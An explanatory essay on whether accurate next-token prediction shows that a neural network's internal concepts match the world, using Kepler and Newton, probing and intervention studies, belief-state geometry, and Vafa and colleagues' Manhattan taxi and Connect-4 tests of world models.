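# Can predictive accuracy certify that a model's internal concepts match reality?

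## What does it mean for a model's concepts to match reality?

A predictive model is a program that takes in data about a system and forecasts data it has not received, such as the next word of a sentence or the next position of a planet. Most of the powerful ones today are neural networks, which people train rather than program rule by rule. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the forecasts are good, but the people who run it do not choose how the finished network organises its subject. They can easily measure how good the forecasts are, but it is much harder for them to see whether the network's concepts match the things and quantities that actually produced the data. It would therefore be convenient if good forecasts were enough to show that they match. Astronomers faced a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, and researchers who study neural networks still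 use their case as the standard example.

### Kepler and Newton

Johannes Kepler found rules for calculating where the planets would be. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from Sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The rules were far more accurate than anything before them, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, notes that they sometimes missed by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width. Later in the century Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

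F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet circling one sun, Kepler's ellipse follows from this law. So does a good deal that Kepler's rules do not touch, including the tides, the paths of comets and the flattened shape of the Earth. The law also implies that the ellipses are slightly wrong, because the planets pull on one another.

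In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues contrast two ways a computer could predict a planet's next position. A Keplerian model fits an ellipse to all the positions so far and continues the curve. A Newtonian model takes the planet's last two positions, computes the force on it and steps the motion forward. Both predict the next position correctly on an undisturbed orbit, but only the Newtonian model computes a force. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), attributes Newton's advantage to "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks", such as predicting the flight of a cannonball.

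In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) arranges the history of planetary theory as a ladder. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between his own observations, Kepler derived positions from a geometrical figure, Newton derived the figure from a force, and Gauss traced the inverse square to a field that spreads evenly from a point through three-dimensional space. Every rung leaves something out, and Newton's law turned out to be a limiting case of Einstein's, so it would be too simple to call Newton's concepts real and Kepler's false. "Reality" therefore has to mean a chosen description of a system at some level of detail. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by training networks on systems whose rules they wrote themselves, such as a simulated solar system or a board game, so that nobody disputes the right answer.

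### How a network learns to predict

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind current language models, and they learn by next-token prediction. A token is one item from a fixed list. In text it is usually a word or part of a word: the mathematician Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "tickled" into two tokens and "echidna" into three. A token can just as well stand for a square on a game board, a turn at a street corner, or a planet's coordinate rounded to a grid. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then nudges the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really did come next gets a slightly higher probability. For a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ the procedure tries to lower the quantity

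−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

known as the loss, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct token at position i. No board, map or force appears in that formula. A network can lower the loss by any route that leads to better probabilities.

One such route is to memorise the training examples. To catch this, researchers train the network on part of their data and score it on the rest. The score on the unseen part is called held-out accuracy. A high one is good evidence that the network has found some regularity in the data, since memorised examples help little with new sequences. But the unseen examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the score measures performance on that source. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the ranking of models tends to carry over from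 one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar.

### Reading and changing the inside of a network

A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer rewrites these lists in turn, and the last layer turns them into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They vary with the input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. A pattern of activations that stands for some feature of the input is a representation of that feature.

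To look for a representation, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes the activations as input and predicts a chosen quantity, such as whether a particular square holds a black disc. They keep the probe simple, often just a weighted sum (a linear probe), because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from the information about the input that remains in the activations. Even a simple probe can mislead. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography, so decoding a world map from a language model does not by itself show that the network did any work to build it. They suggest checking whether an equally simple probe does as well on the raw input.

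An intervention goes further than a probe because the experimenter changes the activations and watches the output. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* describes an imaginary crow that follows games of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, and lays out seeds on a windowsill to match the position. A prankster moves some of the seeds. The crow looks at them again and calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position, which is strong evidence that it had been consulting the seeds. Li and colleagues describe a real network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, that contained a single unit whose activation followed the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

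### World models

Probes and interventions require a statement of what the network is supposed to have learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of states, Φ, and a map φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). A state contains whatever determines what can happen next. In Othello, the input is the list of moves so far, the state is the resulting board, and φ amounts to replaying the moves. For orbits, the input is a sequence of past positions, and the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model has learned the world model if its output depends on inputs only through their states, meaning that the output can be written as g(φ(x)) for some function g.

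A world model's states may be much simpler than the world. Li and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network receives camera images of a living room. The room is complicated, but the network may need only the robot's position on a floor plan to steer, and they count the floor plan as a good world model.

### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that a network's concepts match the world can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

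The weakest requirement for a match is that a simple probe can decode the state of the world from the model's activations. Successful decoding shows that the activations contain this information in an accessible form.

A probe can decode the state from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that state to produce its outputs. Suppose one half of the activations holds a perfect copy of the board, but the later layers take their input only from the other half. The probe would succeed even though the board plays no part in the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result as a proposition that a readout may decode a quantity even when changing that quantity leaves the prediction unchanged. Something like this happens in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on human vision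 in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. It also cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. Researchers usually test for use with interventions, which can show that a feature only partly determines the output. For example, the mood unit in the review network affects the tone of the text but does not by itself determine the next character.

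A more demanding claim is that a model's concepts guide how it learns new tasks. A few examples of a new task never determine the answers for all other inputs, so any learner has to fill in the rest, and the kinds of function it tends to settle on are its inductive bias. If a network has learned the structure of Othello, then a little further training on a new question about the game (fine-tuning) should lead it to answers that depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues based their inductive bias probe on this idea, and later applied it to a transformer trained on orbits. In the simplest version, they randomly assign each state a 0 or a 1, fine-tune the network on a small set of inputs labelled that way, and see how it labels the remaining inputs. They repeat this with new random assignments and check whether inputs that lead to the same state receive the same label. They can't measure accuracy,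 because several ways of labelling the unseen states are equally legitimate. A network might use the board to find legal moves and still fail this test, for instance if its answers to a new question depended on the last few moves.

The remaining claim is that the network groups inputs the same way the world does. In Othello, the same moves played in a different order can lead to the same board. A network that treats those two sequences differently draws a false distinction, and one that treats two different boards alike misses a real distinction. Let ψ(x) be the group into which the network in effect puts input x. Its grouping matches the world's grouping, φ, if ψ(x) = ψ(x′) exactly when φ(x) = φ(x′). Both directions of this condition matter, because a network that gave every input the same answer would never draw a false distinction but would be useless. We can apply this standard to a network's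 activations, its outputs, or its behaviour on new tasks, and the results may differ.

### Harmless relabelling and coarse groupings

The matching condition just given depends only on whether two inputs fall in the same group, so renaming the groups does no harm. For example, one Othello program might record each disc as black or white, while another records it as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either record into the other without loss, so the two programs have the same concepts. A probe may still find one record and miss the other. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that probes of an Othello-playing transformer decoded black and white with about 75 per cent accuracy, and mine and yours with over 99 per cent. The lower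 figure reflects a poor choice of labels for the probe.

Relabelling also makes it harder to distinguish Kepler's description from Newton's. For one planet and one sun, the ellipse, the planet's place on it, and the direction and period of its motion carry the same information as the planet's position and velocity and the strength of the Sun's pull. So if we compare only states, a sufficiently complete Keplerian description is a relabelling of the Newtonian one. The two differ in what a learner can easily do next, such as compute a force or add a second planet. A definition of world models in terms of states leaves out the laws that connect those states, and the claim about new tasks fills much of that gap.

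Unlike relabelling, coarse grouping loses information. Suppose a network groups together all boards that allow the same legal next moves, a grouping known as the next-token partition. It never splits a single board between groups, and every distinction it makes is real, but it misses some distinctions between boards. Formally, ψ(x) = c(φ(x)) for some function c that merges states. This is a partial match rather than an error. It is enough for listing legal moves, but it does not capture the full board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, and they may also differ in who is winning.

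### What certification demands

Certifying that a model has the right structure takes more than supporting evidence. Predictive accuracy certifies the structure if no model with the wrong structure could match that accuracy. A single equally accurate rival with a different structure therefore rules out certification, however plausible the favoured structure may be on other grounds.

By that standard, the accuracy of Kepler's rules certified very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate. All seven used an ellipse, but only Kepler's and Jeremiah Horrocks's used the rule of equal areas to locate the planet on it. Others replaced that rule with various geometrical constructions. Even the ellipse was less certain than it seems now. The orbit of Mars is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long,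 and for planets other than Mars and Mercury, nobody could tell an ellipse from an off-centre circle. Astronomers were still asking which method, if any, to prefer, and they could not decide by comparing accuracy.

Much depends on what "could not" means. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, without containing anything that deserves to be called a model of the game. If such a table counts as a rival, accuracy certifies almost nothing. But the table is feasible only because tic-tac-toe is a tiny game. Williamson found no Google results for even the three-word phrase "tickled an echidna", so a predictor of English cannot predict well just by looking up what followed the same words before. He also gives the example of a symbol hidden in the middle of a geometry proof, which a reader can identify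 with near certainty by following the argument but otherwise has to guess from the available letters. He concludes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This is a persuasive argument against pure memorisation, but it does less to show which structure the system has, since all seven of the orbital methods also embodied some sort of understanding.

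The guarantee, where it exists, also holds in only one direction. A wrong structure may score as well as a right one, which may itself score badly for a while. For example, Newton's theory was wrong by a factor of two about the slow turning of the Moon's orbit until Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved the discrepancy some two decades after Newton's death. Opposition to Newton's law finally ended because it accounted for the planets' often substantial departures from Kepler's ellipses. This was also a success of predictive accuracy, but on observations that rival methods could not fit.

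## Would perfect prediction prove that the structure is right?

None of the seven orbital methods was perfect, so a defender of accuracy could reply that accuracy failed to rule out the rivals only because they all made errors. A model that predicted perfectly might have no rivals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues proved a theorem to that effect for systems with a finite number of states.

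### What exact prediction guarantees

The theorem concerns deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state δ(q, a) for each state q and token a. A street map can take this form, with intersections as states and turns as tokens. An illegal token, such as a turn where there is no street, leads to a reject state with no way out, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. Given a sequence s, a predictive model m assigns probability m(a | s) to each possible next token a.

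Vafa and colleagues define two properties. The model *recovers* the automaton if, after every valid sequence, the continuations it can generate are exactly those that the automaton allows from the state reached. It has *exact next-token prediction* if, after every valid sequence s leading to a state q,

m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) is not the reject state.

A model has the first property if and only if it has the second (their Proposition 2.3), even though the second looks weaker because it concerns one token at a time.

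One direction is immediate, since a single token is a continuation of length one. For the other direction, take any continuation a₁a₂…aₖ of a valid sequence s. It is valid only if each token is legal at the point where it appears, because a sequence that enters the reject state can never leave it. By assumption, the model gives a₁ a positive probability exactly when a₁ is legal. If it is, then s followed by a₁ is also a valid sequence, so the same assumption applies to a₂, and so on through aₖ. The model can therefore generate exactly the valid continuations.

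This result covers the states as well as the sequences. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, for any two states of an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is possible from one but not the other. Anyone with unlimited access to an exact model could therefore work out which sequences lead to the same state by comparing what the model can generate after each. If ψ(x) is the set of continuations that the model can generate after x, then ψ groups inputs exactly as the world's φ does. In this sense, every exact model has the same structure, and perfect accuracy certifies it. The exception is states that differ in the world but allow the same continuations. A full Othello board allows no further moves, so an exact predictor of legal moves need not distinguish a full board on which Black won from one on which White won.

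The guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are exact after *every* valid sequence, which no test can check. With three possible turns at each corner, there are about 3.5 billion routes of twenty turns, and routes can be any length. Nearly exact prediction isn't enough, because a model can predict next tokens almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the automaton. Trained networks also tend to give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as possible only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

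The guarantee also covers only outputs. The lookup table for tic-tac-toe predicts the next token exactly, as does a program that keeps track of the board. A model can therefore achieve recovery in this sense with any internal organisation that produces the right outputs.

### Histories that an exact predictor must separate

Proposition 2.3 considers only whether a token is possible, but in most data some possible tokens are much likelier than others. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, deals with this case. It places two histories x and x′ in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow:

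P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every possible future.

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same forecasts. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield showed in 2001 that the best possible predictor has to distinguish histories in different causal states, but never needs to distinguish histories in the same one. The name "causal state" can mislead, because the definition takes no account of what caused the histories.

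Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed 0. After either history, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the next-token partition groups the two together. But if the next bit is 0, the histories become 010, which must be followed by 0, and 100, which must be followed by 1. A predictor that had discarded the difference between 01 and 10 would have to guess that following bit.

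This argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which carry forward only their current activations. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens and might compute the difference from them when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore used the theory to form hypotheses about transformers, which they then tested.

### Belief states inside transformers

They generated their data with hidden Markov models, in which a system jumps at random between hidden states and emits a token at each jump. Even someone who knows all the jump probabilities has to infer the current state from the tokens. The best available estimate is a belief state, η, which lists a probability for each hidden state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

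η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its tokens, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 final-layer activations to the ideal beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the remaining data when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. This was the first demonstration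 that next-token training produces such a geometry in transformers.

The other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched the distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. However, no single layer held the whole pattern, so the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together.

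These results fit the theory, but they do not show that an accurate network must have this arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so perfect accuracy cannot certify that a network represents them that way. They also point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens. They expect a network to learn beliefs over the states of the smallest one, which need not be the one that produced the data. They did not test whether their networks use the beliefs that the regression found.

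### Separate parts and hidden causes

Later experiments used more complicated worlds. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a list of 432, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. There are two natural ways to track such a system. A joint record covers every combination of hidden states and needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored record treats each process separately and needs only 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes are independent, either record can be converted into the other without loss, so both support the same predictions and we cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

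The trained transformer nevertheless learned the factored record. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations, whereas the joint record would have taken 135. A wider network with ample room for the joint record behaved similarly. The group then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens are noise, beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and a factored record loses information. The networks' activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if the noise was heavy enough. Transformers therefore seem to have an inductive bias towards separate parts, even where the parts are not quite separate. That bias will help in a world made of parts, but it also means that the structure came partly from the learner. In these processes, the belief about each part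 also corresponds one-to-one with the prediction of its next output, so the experiment could not show whether a network keeps distinctions that matter only for later outputs.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, added interventions. Their data consist of triplets: a cause that is + or − with equal probability, and two effects that each match the cause with probability p. The three tokens arrive in random order. If p is 0.8 and the network has seen one + effect, the cause is + with probability 80 per cent; after two + effects, it is about 94 per cent. On the scale of log-odds each effect simply adds or subtracts

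λ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on three sets of symbols with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one set, they never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects.

The networks developed a direction in their activations that tracked whether the effects seen so far favoured + or −. When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activations along this direction, the forecasts for the cause and for the unseen effect moved together, about as Bayes' rule prescribes, so the networks were using the encoded belief to make their forecasts. In the combination withheld from training, the forecasts leaned the right way, but the networks gave two agreeing effects less than twice the weight of one.

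Perfect prediction would not establish what caused what. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their set-up cannot reveal the precise causal role of the hidden variable. A cause with two effects has the same statistics as a chain in which the first variable causes the second and the second causes the third. Since the tokens arrive in random order, an exact predictor of one arrangement is also an exact predictor of the other. The two arrangements differ in what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the variables, and decoding could not recover that difference from a network trained only on these triplets.

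### One picture, two networks

The hand-built transformer is only one special case. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that have matching outputs and are small enough to examine neuron by neuron. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and any neuron's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

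The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking favourites from 15 variants at a time while an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues took one that draws a skull and rewrote it in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights (adjustable parameters) and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to output the same pixels. The evolved network generated the target pixels, so the right internal structure is known.

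The two skulls look identical, but the networks are organised very differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early neurons and later ones build on it, with distinct neurons for features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy's neurons show irregular patterns, and the two sides do not match until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the copy it produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate mechanisms handle a single regularity, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

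An orderly code spread across many neurons can look like noise in each of them, much as probes for black and white discs missed a record of "mine" and "yours". To check for this, Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation. They also moved all the weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of unit. The copy still looked disordered, and the evolved skull still varied in sensible ways.

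Other researchers have questioned how general the disorder is. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues count their factored transformers as a reason for optimism. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent produced partly symmetrical internals when the evolved network's sparse wiring was kept. Repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others from a dense network, which cut its weights from 5,477 to 343, could also bring out clearer structure. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, and the best depth varied from picture to picture. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, a group that includes two of the skull study's authors, instead changed the training by rewarding a network for activations that a second network could easily compress. The rewarded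 network drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network, with more regular internals.

So gradient descent does not have to produce disorder. But these replies also confirm that a network's output does not determine its internal structure, since changes to wiring or training reorganised the internals while the picture stayed almost the same.

These internal differences affect what happens when the networks are trained further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds of network on one region of a picture, for example opening the skull's mouth and closing it again, and measured the damage elsewhere. Over 30 cycles, the gradient-trained networks degraded much more than the evolved ones. The comparison favoured the evolved networks, because most of the target pictures were made by varying one of their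 own weights. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried targets from an image-editing model. The evolved skull was again damaged less, though results varied between targets. When the target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds of network were badly damaged elsewhere. Networks with matching outputs could therefore still behave differently on new tasks, which is the kind of difference an inductive bias probe is meant to detect.

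It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. Each of these networks draws one small picture, and the picture came from a network with tidy internals, so a tidy solution was certain to exist. Kumar and colleagues also offer evidence from GPT-3, an early large language model. It added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly three times out of three but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. These errors are failures of accuracy, so they do not show how an accurate language model is organised.

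### What two identical predictors must share

Exact prediction does constrain one part of many networks, the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that calculate probabilities by the formula

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

Here f(x) is a list of M numbers that the network computes from the input x, and g(y) is a list of M numbers attached to the output y. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, with f(x) as the final-layer activations.

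Suppose two such models, with the same M, give identical probabilities for every input. For any pair of outputs a and b, the denominator cancels when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)].

The right-hand side is the same for both models. Now take M pairs of outputs whose differences g(a) − g(b) point in independent directions in both models. Put these differences into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so

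f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A is invertible and the same for every input, so the two final-layer representations are equal up to a linear map. This property is called linear identifiability. The map is a harmless relabelling, and any linear probe that works on one representation has an exact counterpart for the other.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of M independent differences the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand activations per layer has more than enough outputs, but the Mess3 transformer, with 64 activations and three tokens, has too few. The theorem also assumes that the two networks give identical probabilities on every input, which real training only approaches. It does not constrain the earlier layers, so two networks could agree at the last layer and still differ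 below it as much as the two skull networks do.

The proof does not involve the process that produced the data. The equation for the log ratio shows that, under the diversity condition, f(x) is just a linear re-encoding of the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Histories with the same next-token probabilities but different futures, like 01 and 10 in the earlier example, would therefore receive the same final-layer representation in both models. The models would agree perfectly with each other, but neither would distinguish the two states of the world at that layer. To conclude that the models also match the world, we would have to assume that the world itself generates its tokens by the same formula, from M real quantities f\*(x). The world would then belong to the same family as the models, so an exact model would recover those quantities up to a linear map. For a board game or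 a solar system, we have no general reason to expect the quantities we care about to enter the next-token probabilities in this way.

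## How much does near-perfect prediction leave open?

A model that predicts perfectly has recovered the automaton behind its data, but trained models are only nearly perfect, and near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has recovered even most of the automaton. Vafa and colleagues invented a game in which a model can reach 99 per cent accuracy without recovering any of the underlying structure.

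### A player that ignores the board

In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They may choose any column with room, and keep playing until the grid is full, even after someone has four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, because those seven numbers determine which moves are legal now and later.

A model could ignore all previous moves and always give each column a probability of 1/7. Its move would be illegal only if it chose a full column. With 1,000 rows, each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the game has 1,001⁷ states. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ of these states, or about 99.3 per cent, so the model's move is always legal in them even though it has no information about the board.

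Checking the next move is a weak test here because very different boards allow the same next move. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation tells two different states apart, but it may be long. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode boundary of two states q₁ and q₂ as the set of continuations a₁…aₖ that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, but legal from both without the last move. Suppose two boards differ only in column 3, which has room for six more discs on the first board and three on the second. Playing four consecutive discs into column 3 is then a boundary continuation, since the fourth fits only on the first board. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest boundary continuation also has four moves, but others in the boundary have as many as 30.

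They built two tests on this idea. For *compression*, they pick a state and two different histories that lead to it. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if it accepts any continuation after one history but not the other. The average score is the compression precision. For *distinction*, they pick histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states q₁ and q₂, and compare the model's boundary with the true one:

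- recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂;
- precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from q₁ but not from q₂.

A model needs to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The random Connect-4 player accepts every continuation after every history, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

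### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the tests to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

One training set contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. A second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic. A third contained 91 million random walks. Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters were trained on each set and tested on origin-destination pairs that did not occur in training.

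By ordinary standards the models were excellent. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-paths model really were the shortest. Linear probes could usually decode the current intersection from the last layer. The compression and distinction scores were much less flattering:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
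|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model almost never confused different states, but for half the states, the continuations it accepted depended on which route had led there. This inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations, since the model's compression precision was 100 per cent when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead.

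A model can score 0.50 even if its predictions are rarely inconsistent, so the score doesn't measure how much of the map it has learned. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations and failed the pair if even one token had a probability above 0.01 after one history but not after the other. If those continuations averaged 40 turns, the test would cover 1,200 tokens, and a model with random inconsistencies in about one in 1,700 tokens would fail half the time. The score also depends on the threshold. At 0.0001, the random-walk model's compression precision rose to 0.79 with almost no loss of distinction recall. At one in a million, precision reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because nearly every token now passed the threshold. No threshold they tried gave this model a perfect score on both tests, and the two shortest-path models scored poorly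 at every threshold.

### Impossible streets and closed roads

To show the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and streets, and added a street only when a route made an illegal turn, choosing the one that allowed as many of the following turns as possible. Even with this generous method, the random-walk model's map contained streets that passed over other streets, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

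A model with a correct internal map might also yield a messy reconstructed map if it made occasional errors. As a control, the researchers generated routes from the true map and relabelled a random turn in 20 per cent of them, matching the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. Randomly scattered errors therefore do not explain the model's map, but the control does not rule out errors that cluster in particular conditions.

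The researchers also tested the models on detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-paths model's routes were valid. This fell to 69 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8 per cent with a 10 per cent chance. The random-walk model did far better, with 97 per cent of its routes valid when half the turns were detours and 74 per cent when three quarters were. Its training routes wandered all over the city, whereas the shortest-paths model's training routes contained no wrong turns. But someone with a street map can replan after a wrong turn without practice, so the sharp drop in valid routes suggests that the shortest-paths model was not relying on such a map.

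Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two Othello models. They also tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. A state in these puzzles is the set of seatings that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer, but its compression precision was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that allowed the same seatings. The best compression precision was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

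A highly accurate model can also recover the underlying structure. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes transformers that write out intermediate steps as they track a changing state. They were almost perfectly accurate, and they had also recovered the underlying automaton, according to a version of the compression and distinction tests based on which neurons were active.

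### A good map and a poor sense of position

A model may make illegal turns because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a correct map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections.

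Interventions showed that the model uses this information. Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for the other intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the right move for the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they added the direction for a random intersection. They also found evidence of the streets in the model. When they injected an intersection's direction and fed in a legal turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets.

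They trace the illegal turns to interference. The model fits most of the variation among its thousands of intersection directions into 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap, and signals for wrong intersections can overwhelm a weak signal for the right one. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still leave the next move legal. The model's map partly groups intersections by their legal turns, but it still separates the intersections within each group.

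The signal for the true position was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1 per cent of those on ordinary training-style routes, but 5.4 per cent of those on the routes between random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps. The model's errors therefore cluster in a way that the control with random errors could not reproduce.

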